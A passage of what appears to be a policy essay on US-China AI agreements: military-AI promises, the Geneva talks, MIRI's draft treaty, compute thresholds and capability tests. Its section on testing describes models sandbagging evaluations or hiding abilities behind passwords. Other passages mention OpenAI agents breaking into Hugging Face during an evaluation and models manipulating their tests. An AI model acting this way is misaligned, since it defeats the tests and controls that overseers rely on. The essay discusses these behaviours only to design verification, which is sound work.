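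Finally, an agreed prohibition establishes what later inspectors should look for. By the time the verification technology is ready, states have already argued about definitions and appointed the officials who will deal with the inspectors. Chemical weapons controls developed in roughly this order, with a ban on use in 1925 and an inspectorate only in 1997. The risk is that states sign the prohibition, take credit for it and never create the inspectorate.

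### A promise in Shenzhen

The latest such promise concerns military decisions. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced it on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen summit. According to AsiaOne, he said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", or super intelligence. He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

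Those are different rules. A drone that picks out one soldier and fires is making a military decision, but hardly launching a major operation. The leaders ruled this out under Bessent's first wording, but may have allowed it under his last. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who approves each target or one who switched the system on that morning.

The Chinese account is less detailed. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua doesn't report that the two sides agreed to this, and it doesn't mention military decisions. It does report that they agreed on an action plan for "strategic stability" between the countries, so it could also have reported an agreement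 on AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

No written statement from the talks contains the promise to keep humans in charge of military AI. Nobody has published a definition of a military decision, a list of the systems covered or a procedure for either army. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the promise will work. The lack of written terms matters more than the lack of inspections. An American officer can't refuse an order by citing a treasury secretary's interview, and a Chinese officer has no public statement from Beijing to cite. If a newspaper exposed an autonomous strike system, either government could say the agreement never covered it.

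The promise also required very little of either government. Bessent insisted that it had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week. Still, each government could turn the promise into a real rule without letting in inspectors, just by publishing the sentence and writing it into military orders. There is a precedent from 2024, when, as the Global Call's organizers point out, the two countries' leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

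### All night in Geneva

While the leaders were in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were trying to get a similar idea into law. At that week's review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, they discussed whether to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That campaign favors a ban, but press reports put the number higher.

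UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, after an all-night session. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. Most states wanted a mandate to do so, but the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision, and Russia objected. The conference settled for asking countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the diplomats failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

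Russia wasn't the only obstacle. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from big arms producers, including the United States. Less than a day before the conference ended, Bessent said on television that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but the United States was apparently unwilling to let that principle become law.

The vote count is good evidence that many governments want a rule on this use of AI, even though the Oxford researchers found that rules on AI-enabled weapons are among the hardest to verify. It is much weaker evidence that such a rule would restrain the countries that matter most. The Global Call's organizers cite as a model the 1997 landmine treaty, which willing states wrote on their own. Willing states could do the same for AI, but their treaty would start out without the countries with the biggest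 armies.

### Safety in parallel

Perhaps the two leading AI powers don't need to bind each other yet. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", meaning that each country should make its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks a binding, enforceable agreement is probably impossible right now and treats one as a bonus.

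Sheehan would still have the American and Chinese governments talk, mainly to share methods for testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Sharing these methods is risky because learning to test for an ability can help someone build it. He suggests weighing how much safer each technique would make a model against how much more capable. If it would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to have it. China could share what it has learned from several years of registering and testing models. He doesn't want China to trade safety measures for looser chip controls, because he expects half-hearted concessions to achieve little.

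None of this relies on trust. Sheehan wouldn't want the Americans to believe Chinese officials just because they say they take a risk very seriously. But a long technical conversation shows whether the other side has thought about the problem, which helps predict what it will do. This matters where fear alone would ruin an agreement. Even without inspections, good conversations could keep each state from putting the chance that its rival is building a prohibited system at one half or more.

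Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du make a similar case in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). They argue that the United States can gain from cooperation without trusting China or slowing down, because both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and third countries.

Sheehan's approach stops working when a government sees a chance to gain at the other's expense. A government will test its models for pathogen design out of self-interest, because a leak could kill its own citizens. But self-interest alone won't make it give up a model that promises military superiority if it believes it can control the model. In the original payoff table, self-interest produces the race. Sheehan concedes that his approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. It is a good plan for safety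 measures that each government has its own reasons to adopt, and those may be most of what the two governments can manage this year. Prohibitions are for cases where self-interest doesn't lead a government to restrain itself.

### Can a treaty rely on capability tests?

Limits on capabilities, unlike limits on uses, require measuring what a model can do, and the tests for this are the weakest part of the case for capability limits.

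Supporters of compute limits point out that tests come late. A test can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Zhang and Du argue that the boundary between a model and the outside world seems to be getting harder to enforce, citing incidents in which OpenAI's systems got around their constraints.

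Tests can miss abilities. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack once in 1,000 attempts. Testers who try 100 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing it succeed. A criminal who tries 5,000 times has a more than 99% chance of at least one success. Better instructions, new tools or extra training may also raise the success rate after the test, so a model that passed in March could be over the treaty's limit in June. A treaty would have to specify how hard testers must try and which later improvements count.

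Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can also make test results misleading. A government could hide a dangerous ability by training its model to fail certain questions unless they come with a secret password. Testers are more likely to bring out the hidden ability if they can retrain the model themselves, but few governments would give a rival's experts that much access. If a model recognizes the test and has learned that high scores lead to restrictions, it might also underperform without instructions from anyone, and its government would then report a false result in good faith.

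Tests are much better at proving a violation than at proving compliance, and a nervous rival mostly wants proof of compliance. If a model carries out the attack, it clearly has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have been unlucky, or the model may be hiding the ability.

Supporters of capability limits can partly answer this objection by testing models during training and stopping early. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of hacking exercises. Its score might rise by up to 15 points between tests, and the tests might understate its ability by up to 20 points. Developers would then have to stop as soon as a test shows 60 − 15 − 20 = 25%. These numbers are invented, but the method is sound if someone can set an upper limit on both errors. Testing more often reduces the first error. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms,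 makes any limit on the second unreliable, because a model that can hide 20 points of ability may be able to hide 60.

So it helps to have warning signs that don't depend on a score. The Venice scientists proposed that national authorities commit to registering models, reporting incidents, and setting tripwires and contingency plans, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. A tripwire is a sign, chosen in advance, that obliges people to act. The GCSP article suggests that critical incidents might include the theft of a model's weights, a harmful autonomous cyberattack, or deception that gets around safety measures. On this approach, a single proven case of sandbagging could trigger the duty to stop, whatever the model's score, and testers wouldn't need to know how much the model was hiding.

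Companies already have rules restricting dangerous capabilities. The Global Call's organizers quote OpenAI's policy to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyberattack ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI can change its own rule, but a treaty could make governments enforce a common version.

However, someone has to report the warning sign. Zhang and Du point out that disclosure makes everyone safer while the burden falls on the discloser, and that it may expose weaknesses to attackers. A developer that reports a sandbagging model has to stop work, while a competitor that doesn't report the same discovery can continue. Evaluators who work inside the companies, as a few now do, would make such a discovery harder to hide, but a rival government would still have to believe that they are free to speak.

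## The case for combining verifiable limits with broader duties

A rival government may one day be able to confirm the size of a training run, but it can't tell from the size whether the model can take down a power grid. Capability tests come closer to answering that, but the rival has to trust the testers. A layered agreement combines verifiable limits with duties on capabilities or uses that are harder to check. The parties use the measurable limit to decide which developers to watch or stop. Under the broader duty, a developer who gets around that limit still breaks the agreement if its model has a prohibited capability or is put to a prohibited use.

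Many countries' drunk-driving laws combine a measurable limit with a broader duty to drive safely. Police measure alcohol because they have no instrument for measuring bad judgment at the wheel. Driving over the limit is an offense even if the person drives well, but a driver under the limit can still commit an offense by weaving across the road or by driving after taking a drug the breath test doesn't detect.

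### Filter, hard cap or stopgap

Designers disagree about what should happen when a developer exceeds an agreement's compute limit. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and two developers want to exceed it, one to build a model for cyberattacks and the other a harmless weather model.

If crossing the line triggers testing rather than a ban, a developer building a cyberattack model and one building a weather model may both cross it, but both must let examiners test their models during development. The examiners will stop the cyberattack model if their tests are good enough, and the weather model will be delayed by a few weeks.

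If the computing threshold is a hard cap, neither developer may exceed it, whatever the model is for. The agreement then also needs to ban certain research, because otherwise the first developer could look for a way to produce the same model with less computing.

A stopgap can look like either of these at first, but its parties see the compute threshold as a temporary substitute for a capability limit and agree on what would let them remove it. Several supporters of compute limits describe their own proposals this way. Scher and colleagues, who would prefer a capability limit, suggest lifting their restrictions only after researchers have had years of success in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They think this may take decades. A stopgap that lasts decades is a hard cap for most practical purposes, and a government should probably judge it as one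 before signing.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed hard-cap design is the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its broad duty is in Article I, which prohibits the parties from developing or deploying superintelligence and from activities that "materially advance" toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

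Inspectors could not apply that definition, because the only conclusive proof that a system met it would come too late. Article II therefore adds a test they can apply. If a developer trains a model beyond the draft's limits without authorization, the parties assume that the developer was trying to build superintelligence. A government that discovers an illegal training run doesn't have to prove what the model would have been able to do.

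Article IV sets the limits. The right-hand column shows how long a run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are about as fast as the H200.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
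| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an older model | Prohibited | More than 73 days |

In the monitored band, a developer must hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. A technical body set up by the parties can ask for copies of the unfinished model, and can pause the training if it sees worrying abilities or behavior. So the draft also screens training runs below its hard cap, and capabilities are judged there, on fairly small models.

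The lower limit addresses models built before the agreement. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of them, so no treaty could stop people from using those models. But a treaty can forbid large amounts of post-training, the additional training a model receives after its main training. The draft counts all further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training.

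This leaves a gap, because people could go on using the cyberattack model if a company had trained it before the agreement took effect. The draft's broad duty is about superintelligence, and an attack on a power grid doesn't require AI that advanced. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft covers such attacks separately, in a suggested path toward the agreement. The United States and China would start with a joint commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, even though neither could verify much at that point. They would begin tracking chips within their own borders at the same stage, and negotiate verifiable limits on training later.

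### Does the arithmetic work?

Under Article V, every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Smaller clusters can stay where they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that they are too slow to matter much, because 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

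Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate in an 8-bit number format and achieve 50% of their peak speed. They give an H100's peak as 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. The 8-bit peak is about twice that, so half of it is again 990 trillion. For 16 chips:

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 731 days

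The institute's figure is correct. It is also suitably pessimistic, because a developer working in 16-bit at 40% of the peak would need about five years.

The same arithmetic is less reassuring for the post-training limit. Sixteen chips reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so somebody with half a million dollars could download a powerful older model and retrain it past the limit on hardware that no inspector visits. Ten such clusters working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time, if the training method tolerates slow connections between them. This would be illegal because the draft counts chips that work together as a single cluster, but someone would still have to detect it.

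The smallest data centers would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The institute concedes that a limit of 16 chips "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". It also acknowledges that ease of monitoring generally favors higher thresholds, but it gave this consideration little weight.

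Some people prefer compute limits partly because outsiders can verify them, but base the 10^24 FLOP threshold on the danger. They fear that a threshold high enough to monitor comfortably might also allow someone to build a superintelligence. If they are right, a limit that is easier to check would be worth very little. But a reader who thinks superintelligence needs far more than 10^24 FLOP could accept their argument and still want a higher limit.

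### Why the draft needs both layers

As Scher and colleagues argue, developers could still improve their methods under a compute limit alone, and could scale up existing methods under a research ban alone.

The chip limits would also become less effective over time without a ban on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, the model that takes two years to train on 16 chips would take eight months a year later, and less than three months the year after that. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers. A sudden breakthrough would be worse because it might come with little warning, and a completely different approach to AI might never need many chips.

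Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on training methods that work across scattered sites, because both would make the other rules harder to verify. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal. A division of the technical body would classify restricted research as either banned or controlled, and researchers could pursue controlled work under monitoring.

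Checking compliance means keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. The United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. These methods might well reveal a large secret laboratory, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller project might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware.

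The two layers reinforce each other. Developers in the monitored band may use only methods from an approved list. If inspectors reading the training code find an unfamiliar technique, they have evidence that somebody has been doing banned research, even though they never saw the research. The chip limits also reduce what a government can gain from such research, because a secret method is most valuable on a large cluster, where inspectors are present.

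This works only if the research bans slow progress enough for the compute limits to remain effective. The institute acknowledges this by describing its thresholds as gambles. It is betting that nobody can build a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods that exist when the agreement begins, or with 10^22 FLOP using any methods that illegal research later produces.

The draft also assumed, in August 2025, that running existing models couldn't speed up AI research much. If it could, Scher and colleagues write, an agreement would also have to control what models do after training. By September 2026, according to Wagman, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was pointing to an acceleration in AI-assisted development. An updated draft would probably need a third layer to cover the use of models for research, and it is harder to verify how models are used than to verify that nobody is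 training a new one.

### Thresholds that trigger tests

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that uses one compute threshold as a filter, with no automatic prohibition above it. The earlier proposals they reviewed had starting thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and some added higher tiers above which only an international laboratory, or nobody, could train models. They leave the number to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, which would also revise it.

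A developer above the threshold would have to admit examiners from a safety institute or another public body during training, at intervals the institutes approve. These examiners would need more access than an ordinary user, in some cases including the model's weights. If the institutes judged a model an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to ensure that its development paused. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security, its risk management and whether its staff take safety seriously. Ideally, the treaty would also apply to military models.

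It is hard to decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe, and they describe a disagreement over the burden of proof. Luca Righetti suggests designing tests that would clearly persuade policymakers a model is dangerous enough to justify stopping, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. The treaty is closer to the second view, because the institutes have to be convinced that the risk is acceptable. The filter therefore becomes a hard cap if nobody can produce convincing evidence, since every model above the threshold has to wait.

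It could also become very lenient, depending on who does the testing. Scholefield and colleagues report a concern that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country, so each would have to accept the others' results. Suppose American officials confirm that a Chinese company has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and that Chinese examiners have tested it. The compute threshold is useful for identifying which models should be tested, but the Americans would still have to trust the examiners' word that this one can't take down a power grid. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. Inspections would help with chips and data centers sooner than with the tests, because the tests involve secrets.

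The EU's AI Act already has a filter of this kind. Its category of "general purpose AI models with systemic risk" covers general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Once a developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that its model belongs in the category, though Scholefield and colleagues describe this threshold as the definition itself. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risks. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

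The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers evidence such as test results, the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and how many people and businesses use the model. The threshold is therefore enough to decide ordinary cases and shifts the burden of proof to the developer, but officials can still exempt models above it or include models below it.

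The EU AI Act is probably the neatest legal example of combining verifiable limits with broader duties, but a treaty couldn't simply copy it. The European Commission has authority over companies that sell in Europe and can demand information from them, but no one has that kind of authority over both the United States and China. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, which would worry a rival most.

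### Proposals from the autumn of 2026

Several newer proposals also combine things that people can count with things that somebody has to judge.

Wagman would have governments agree on when to slow or pause AI development, rather than negotiate how fast it may proceed. They would choose warning signs in advance, and specified steps in development would slow or pause once there were signs that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards.

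In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), the legal scholars Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), proposes constraining how companies develop and deploy frontier models, in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit.

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for action within companies, between companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, with evaluators embedded in the laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

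| Proposal | What someone can measure | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wagman | Growth in the use of compute and AI chips | Whether the growth is unusual, whether models are manipulating their tests, and how close they are to dangerous abilities |
| Martin and Kelly | Whatever parts of development and deployment outsiders can verify directly | Whether reports are honest and what an audit's findings mean |
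| Amodei, September | Whether evaluators are inside the companies | Whether safety work is keeping up |
| Amodei, November | The length of the wait, and whether the assessments and tests took place | Whether a model is "much stronger" and whether a training run is too risky |

The items in the measured column are less clear-cut than they look. Anyone can count 60 days, but the count starts only when someone decides that a model is much stronger than the last one. Compute use can rise sharply because a company is training a new model or because millions of people have started using an old one. Wagman's agreement would need to define "unusual", because otherwise each government would probably apply the word only to the other's growth.

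The proposals also use compute measurements differently. In MIRI's draft, crossing 10^24 FLOP is a violation by itself. In Wagman's, rising compute is one warning sign among several, so a small model that manipulates its tests could also trigger a pause. Wagman's approach covers more of the danger, but a suspicious government can't confirm most of the signs from outside. That matters less for Amodei's November plan, which is meant as domestic legislation, because a government can order its own companies to give it access. But the plan doesn't explain how Beijing would know that an American company had waited. Wagman raises the same question about evaluators inside companies in general.

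This suggests that the better design depends on who has to be convinced. A filter suits a government regulating companies, because the government can demand the access that good tests need. Two rival governments may do better with a hard cap and a short list of broader duties, because each can confirm that the other is obeying the cap without trusting the other's testers. As verification improves, more of the agreement could depend on tests. Shih and colleagues similarly expect that better verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

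### Small models that slip through

If an agreement uses a compute threshold to decide which models to test, it catches a dangerous model only when the model crosses the threshold and testers recognize the danger. Suppose that eight out of ten dangerous models use enough compute to trigger testing, and that testers recognize three quarters of those. The agreement then catches six out of ten. If better training methods bring half of the eight below the threshold, it catches only three, even though the testers are as good as before.

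Most designers respond by planning to revise the threshold. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the interval between revisions ranges from a couple of months to a year. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body tests models from the monitored band to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Its director can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either government could restore the old threshold by not acting.

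The other common answer is to add criteria besides compute, as the EU has done, but each addition has its own problems. According to the research that Scholefield and colleagues review, training algorithms are hard to quantify and there is no standard way to measure data quality. The number of parameters is easier to state, but mostly rises with compute and is harder to monitor. One campaign group would include models expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities, but admits that this would be hard to predict and enforce. Extra criteria let officials act against a small model they already suspect, but are less useful for finding one that nobody has noticed. The EU's criteria also apply only to general-purpose models, so a specialized model for designing viruses might not qualify.

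### Promises that nobody keeps

A government could also respect the measured limit and ignore everything else. It might admit inspectors to every data center, get credit for its openness, and quietly pay twenty researchers to look for a cheaper training method.

MIRI's draft has several provisions against this. Each country would have to set up an agency that penalizes restricted research. Whistleblowers could report to the technical body anonymously, confidentiality agreements couldn't silence them, and the other parties would offer asylum to them and their families. A government planning to cheat would have to assume that any of the twenty researchers could leave and talk. That risk would deter cheating in a large project, but less so in a small, loyal group inside a military laboratory.

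Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the risk is that testing becomes a formality. A national institute that examines its own country's leading company will face pressure to be lenient. It might accept a slightly weaker test one year and a late report the next. Repeated access during training and separate audits of the company's practices give the institute more chances to notice a problem, but they don't make it more independent of its government.

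Neither design makes the weaker layer reliable. The argument for including it anyway is that it may stop some companies and officials, and that a state that ignores it is no freer to build enormous training clusters. This holds as long as the parties don't loosen the measured limit in exchange for the weaker layer. If negotiators raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP because they expect a research ban to compensate, and a state then breaks the ban, everyone is less protected than they would have been under the 10^24 cap alone.

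### Accusations

The broader duties can also do harm when nobody has violated them. An unfriendly government could claim that almost any AI research would "materially advance" toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues note that numerical caps prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language, but their research rules have no such cap.

They try to settle the meaning before anyone makes an accusation. Representatives of all the parties would sit on the division that classifies research, and scientists could ask it in advance whether a project was legal. A government that suspected another would have to notify it, and would be entitled to an acknowledgment within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. After that it could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these a year, and the inspectors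 would have to be acceptable to both sides.

These are sensible ways to prevent harassment, but they may also block legitimate inspections. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the agreement's executive council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Inspectors would already be at declared data centers, so the veto matters most for secret sites, which are the reason for challenge inspections.

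Article XII lets a country take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions can be a response to forbidden research as well as forbidden training. Under the draft, force must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate. The attacker has to explain it publicly and stop once the threat is gone, and the council reviews it. But the evidence about research would often come from interviews and informants, and the attacker is the first to judge whether it is credible.

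Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent. That precedent is hardly reassuring, because American officials had misread Iraq's obstruction of inspectors, according to Coe and Vaynman.

The earlier made-up numbers, with a 10% chance that states keep the broad ban and an 80% chance that they keep a compute limit worth 40% of the danger, give an idea of how much this matters. If the two succeed or fail independently, an agreement with both removes

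10% × 100% + 90% × 80% × 40% = about 39%

Combining the compute limit with the broad ban is better than either alone. But if quarrels over the ban lower the chance that states keep the limit from 80% to 50%, the two together would remove 28%, less than the 32% the limit would remove alone. In this example, the ban is worth including only if states are still at least 61% likely to keep the limit.

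Negotiators can improve those odds by limiting what the broader duties cover. Wagman would restrict them to catastrophic risks that neither government wants, such as systems that copy themselves, evade oversight or enable catastrophic biological or cyber harm. He would leave out surveillance, censorship and military use. Negotiators could also match the response to the quality of the evidence. A confirmed training run of 10^25 FLOP might justify sanctions under MIRI's limits, while a rumor about an algorithm would justify only questions and a request for interviews.

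## Whether a limit on compute still limits capability

Punishing a country for a training run of 10^25 FLOP makes sense only if the size of a run predicts well what the model can do. It did for most of the last decade, and a fairly simple formula describes the relationship.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. During training, each token costs about six operations for every parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. Extra compute therefore buys a larger model, more text to learn from, or both. If the developer balances the two well, the loss follows a curve that researchers call a scaling law:

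loss = E + k × C^(−α)

C is the training compute. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find k and α by experiment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an α of 0.093 in small models, so ten times the compute removes about 19% of the removable loss. A well-known earlier study found 0.154, or about 30%. On either figure, more compute reliably lowers the loss, but each further reduction of the same percentage takes ten times as much compute as the last.

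Abilities improve less smoothly than loss. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but some real tasks, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, also either work or fail.

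The formula holds only for a fixed training method and fixed data, because changing either one changes k and sometimes α. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that scaling laws can't forecast the field as a whole while methods and data are improving quickly. A cap on compute limits C, but developers can still improve both.

### Getting more out of the same run

Better algorithms are the most obvious way to raise capability under a compute limit. The largest known gain came in 2017, when developers began to replace LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, with Transformers, which compare all the tokens in a passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extrapolate the advantage to about 350 times at the scale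 of 2023 training runs. Such an improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that it reduces compute by a larger factor in larger runs. Most of the other changes they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of two each, at any scale.

Developers can also train on better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer models with the gains from newer datasets. The old dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the new ones use software to pick out the most useful text from the whole web. On what they call a naive reading, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from the data. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, is less sure. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model on under 30 billion tokens that matched the largest GPT-2 model on one test, while the original was trained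 on an estimated 100 billion. But OpenAI had probably shown GPT-2 the same text many times, so Gundlach credits better text with a gain of only two to four times.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Part of that reduction comes from leaving out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also can't easily make the small model more capable than its teacher. Under a worldwide cap, nobody could legally train a stronger teacher, but the models from before the cap would still exist. If one of them can attack a power grid, a developer could try to copy that ability into a model well below the compute limit.

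Counting the teacher's compute toward the cap makes some difference. A teacher with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^23 operations to generate a trillion tokens, a fifth of a 10^24 cap. The EU's AI Act counts the compute developers use to generate training data. But according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, no standard definition of training compute exists, and most estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text.

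The same question of definition matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suspects that each company had just scaled up this kind of training.

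Unlike a cap on total training compute, a cap on pretraining doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Lorica relays a warning from Anthropic that a pretraining limit would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Chip designers similarly redesigned their products to fit export rules.

No training cap of either kind covers the compute a model uses after training. A reasoning model can work through a long chain of steps, or try several approaches, before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that on some science and mathematics tests, the first such models gained as much from this as they would have from roughly ten times the training compute. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of running a model to reach a given score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and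 competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to exclude both and estimates the remaining fall at about threefold a year.

Finally, a developer can run many copies of a model at once. The extra attempts can make up for a low success rate, as they would for the criminal who tries an attack 5,000 times. Extra copies help less when a task can't be divided up or nobody can recognize a good answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. Many weak models may likewise be no substitute for a strong one.

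### How fast is the link loosening?

The usual estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the need for compute comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold fall each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite in arguing for restrictions on research. The study covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models, so it describes past progress and may not match the current rate.

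Anson Ho, its first author, has since raised his estimate twice. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single capability scale. They estimated the benefit of compute alone by comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and credited the rest of the improvement over time to methods and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, but this depends heavily on which Llama models they use. The second generation gives a fourfold fall and a later one gives twentyfold. In February 2026, writing for Epoch AI, Ho guessed tenfold once all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

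*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a still higher estimate. For each of several capability levels, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured how fast that minimum fell. It fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the levels. A critic pointed out that the results for single levels range from about twofold to 30,000-fold, which casts doubt on the method. Scher agrees that the exact number deserves little confidence, and his overall guess is 20-fold.

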